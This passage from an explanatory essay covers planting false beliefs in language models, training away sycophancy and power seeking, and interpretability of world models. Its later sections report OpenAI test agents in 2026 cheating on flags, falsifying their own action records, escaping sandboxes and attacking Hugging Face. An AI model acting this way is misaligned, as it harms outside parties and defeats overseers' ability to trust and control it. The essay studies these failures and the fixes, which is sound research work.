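The first row is the least impressive, because the original model already treated many of those statements as plausible. The last row shows which facts training failed to instill. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked what was wrong with a text that stated it. The model seems to have had no single belief about gravity, and its answers depended on the question, whereas the delivery program used one probability of ice everywhere.

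Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and let it write up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. The model rarely reversed a position it had stated early in its reasoning, whether that position was true or false.

Developers would benefit from being able to switch a planted belief on and off. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to make this possible by combining the two methods. It trains a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact to believe whatever appears in a marked part of its instructions. This worked better than instructions alone, but over several turns of argument the model gave up its beliefs more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about one fact.

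These results don't contradict the theory that accurate learning undoes a planted belief, because an argument in a conversation doesn't change a model's weights. The equivalent of the delivery program's weather records would be further training on accurate text. The theory also explains the failures fairly well. Everything else the model has learned about orbits, tides and falling objects is connected with the law of gravity and counts against a cube law, whereas few other facts depend on which tour a golfer joined.

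This should encourage a developer who wants to correct a real mistake, since a true statement will usually agree with the rest of what the model knows. That is an inference, however, because the main experiments inserted errors rather than removing them. Slocum and colleagues also tested only isolated facts, and they say that beliefs about values still need testing.

### Training away a behaviour

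Chen and colleagues used agents to try to correct wrong preferences in small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. They could read each other's results, but they weren't allowed to see the test questions or copy a more capable model's answers.

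On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 0.5 to 0.8 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 scored 60%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

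For most faults the agents settled on one type of repair:

- **Sycophancy.** In 98% of the methods, the model learned from answers of its own that didn't give in to the user.
- **Power seeking.** In 95%, the agents used preference optimization, which shows the model pairs of responses and makes the better one of each pair more likely relative to the worse one.
- **Harmful requests in disguise.** The methods combined training on safe answers with a direct edit to a pattern of activity inside the model that is linked to refusing.
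- **Hiding uncertainty.** The agents began by training on examples of good answers and switched to preference optimization when it worked better.

Across all ten faults, 74% of the methods used text that the model had produced. This suggests that the small models could already give good answers and that training changed how often they did. False beliefs would be much harder to correct this way. A model with the false belief that cakes bake at 450°F will repeat the error in its own answers, even if it politely resists the user's opinions, so the correction has to come from another source.

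The repairs generalized reasonably well. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they improved conduct in almost all the audits. But when the agents aimed at only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full group of agents closed only 23% of the gap in one run and 29% in another.

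Chen and colleagues checked whether the training had damaged the models' other abilities. Scores on a broad knowledge test stayed level or rose for eight of the ten faults, so training on conduct seems to have left most of the models' factual beliefs unchanged. But scores for following instructions fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. These drops passed the check because it used only 200 questions and could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

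They also tried the approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 without most of Anthropic's usual training in good conduct. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and could change only the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it found a set of around 2,400 examples that raised the model's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

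In that experiment, the researchers rejected any method that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it thinks someone is checking has acquired a new belief, and it may behave as badly as ever when it thinks nobody is. Behaviour alone can't distinguish this from a change in preference, because both produce the same behaviour in every audit the model recognises.

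It is also unknown whether the improvements would last if a developer went on to train the repaired model on other tasks with rewards, which Chen and colleagues did not test. Later rewards could undo a trained preference, much as accurate evidence could undo a planted belief. The agent that copied the hidden library learned to cheat during exactly that kind of training.

### Whether beliefs are easier to read than values

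If researchers could find a model's beliefs inside the network, they could check and correct them directly. The LessWrong post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that this is a more realistic goal than reading a model's values, for two reasons. First, useful concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature", may be features of the world more than of any particular mind, in which case different systems would arrive at the same ones and people would recognise them. Second, many other parts of an AI, including the part that makes plans, have to use the world model, so its information should be in a consistent format. Someone who worked out the format could then read all of it. An AI's values and habits need not share a format, so people might have to decipher them one at a time.

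The post then claims that reading the world model would be enough to make an AI safe. An AI that understands people will presumably have a concept of what they want, and a designer who found that concept could train the AI to aim at it. This again defines the utility function indirectly, using the AI's own knowledge. The post admits that people may be too inconsistent for "human values" to refer to anything definite. A designer would also have to choose whose values to use.

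The post includes some evidence against its own argument. Researchers had edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In conversations about the tower, the model responded as if the tower were in Rome, but in conversations about Rome, it didn't mention the tower. This shouldn't happen if a model keeps all its knowledge of Rome in one place. Edits to facts about cheese also didn't carry over to particular cheeses. The post suggests that either researchers had failed to find the unified world model or current systems were not yet capable enough to need one. It argues that an AI can manage with two separate models if it plays chess and debates separately, but needs to combine them if it plays chess against the person it is debating, because a heated argument may distract its opponent from the game.

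The later experiments with planted facts partly support both sides. Mechanistic edits still did badly, so finding and changing the place where a model stores a fact remains hard. But training on varied documents produced beliefs that affected the model's answers on many other subjects. The model trained to believe a false law of gravity even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The network therefore connects these subjects somehow, although nobody can locate the connection.

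Probes are the closest thing to a direct measurement of a model's beliefs, but it isn't entirely clear what they measure. Slocum and colleagues analyzed one of the probes that had detected planted falsehoods and found that it responded partly to how hypothetical and how normal a statement seemed. Their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have been detecting that difference in style, which would be little evidence of whether the model believed the statements.

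Values aren't always hard to find, either. The edit that the agents used against harmful requests relies on work by Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. Refusal is simpler than most values, but in at least this case researchers found a behaviour inside a model more easily than a fact about Rome. The argument that world models will be easier to read is plausible for future systems with a separate planner, but the evidence for present language models doesn't favour either side.

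### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many thousands of agents, each in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Some found a way to communicate through a message board, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

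The agents had at least one important false belief. Each task required them to break into a test program by a particular route and submit a code, called a flag, as proof. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would read their records and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

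If OpenAI had corrected this belief, the agents would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would have cheated successfully. If OpenAI had instead removed the agents' willingness to cheat, an agent with an impossible task would have reported that it couldn't do it. Either repair might have prevented the attack, but only changing the preference would have dealt with the cheating, because more accurate beliefs make an agent better at whatever it is trying to do.

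The test was partly at fault. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The willingness to cheat dated back to earlier training, where OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorized probing of the surroundings had earned rewards and become more common as training went on.

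### Did the agents know what they were attacking?

An agent would need a more accurate belief if it mistook Hugging Face's systems for part of the exercise, but different preferences if it knew they belonged to an outside company and carried on. Early reports leaned towards an innocent explanation. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models may not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

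METR's findings make it hard to interpret the cheating as innocent. Agents extensively researched how to change the records of their own actions because they expected an imagined scorer to object to what the records showed. They managed to falsify part of about 7% of the records METR evaluated, always on a small scale. METR also reports that agents joined the attack "despite recognizing that it was out of scope for their assigned tasks".

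An agent can know that something is out of scope without knowing that it is real and belongs to someone else. One agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also be running the programs it was supposed to break into. It assigned another agent to look for a connection, while noting that the two were probably separate. METR couldn't determine why some agents thought there might be a link, or whether they had good reason to. The coordinating agent seems to have given a link a low probability but thought it worth checking.

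The reports also differ about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is true on either account and would also be true of an agent that was merely confused.

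The agents wrote down their reasoning, which sometimes resembles a textbook calculation of expected utility. One agent considered adding a trick to its final submission that might help if its flag turned out to be wrong. It was more than 90% sure of the flag, and it estimated that the trick had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its own result, so it decided against it. Other agents accepted such risks to gather information for the rest, and METR paraphrases one of them as reasoning that this would be altruistic. A utility function that values only passing the agent's own task does not fit both choices.

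But an agent's written reasoning is incomplete evidence of what it believed, because the reasoning may leave out what determined the choice. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to review about 1,300 very long records. The published reports therefore don't establish how many of the 700 thought they were attacking a real company.

A controlled repeat could come closer. OpenAI could run the same models in a properly sealed copy of the test, with an imitation of the outside company, and vary what it tells the models. The table shows the results to expect under each explanation.

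| What the agents are told | They took the systems for part of the exercise | They knew, and wanted to pass | They knew, and joined because others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | attack | attack | attack |
| The systems are live and belong to an outside company | stop | attack | attack |
| The scorer checks only the flag | stop | stop | attack |

The second message might also work as a reminder to behave, so some agents should get an equally stern reminder with no information in it. Researchers could stop other agents just before they join and ask who owns the systems, or use probes trained on statements about real and simulated companies. The agents might also suspect that the imitation company was fake, and then we would learn little beyond how they behave in a simulation.

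In a related experiment, OpenAI tested how often models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary results, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the same software and standing instructions as customers' versions. The weights were the same, so neither missing knowledge nor a fixed desire to attack can fully explain the behaviour. The instructions encourage models to stay within bounds, and they probably do more than supply information, since many agents in July already recognised that they were out of bounds. In the experiments with planted facts, a few turns of argument were enough to make models abandon beliefs that came from instructions. It would therefore be worth testing whether these instructions still work over several days, with hundreds of other agents urging the model to join in an attack.

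### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan includes changes to both beliefs and preferences. It is adding material about unauthorized access and harm to third parties to its pretraining text, which may affect what its models believe about such acts and how willing they are to commit them. In later training, it is making wider use of reward models that penalize unsafe conduct and training models to be more honest about their uncertainty and failures. It has also set thresholds for how common bad conduct can become during training before it intervenes.

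Much of the plan changes what the agent's acts lead to, rather than its beliefs or preferences. OpenAI is restricting the connections between its test environments and the internet, running risky code in separate virtual machines, and adding independent barriers so that one failure doesn't give access to everything. An agent with a good world model will come to believe that it can't get out, but only because that is true.

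On July 5 and 6, after agents had taken control of an internal server, OpenAI removed the shared password they had used and blocked the weak points it knew about. It resumed the tests on July 7, and on July 8 agents reached the internet through a different weakness. Because blocking the known weak points had not been enough, OpenAI has also extended the monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Staff should get a warning within 30 minutes of a serious sign of trouble, and if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.
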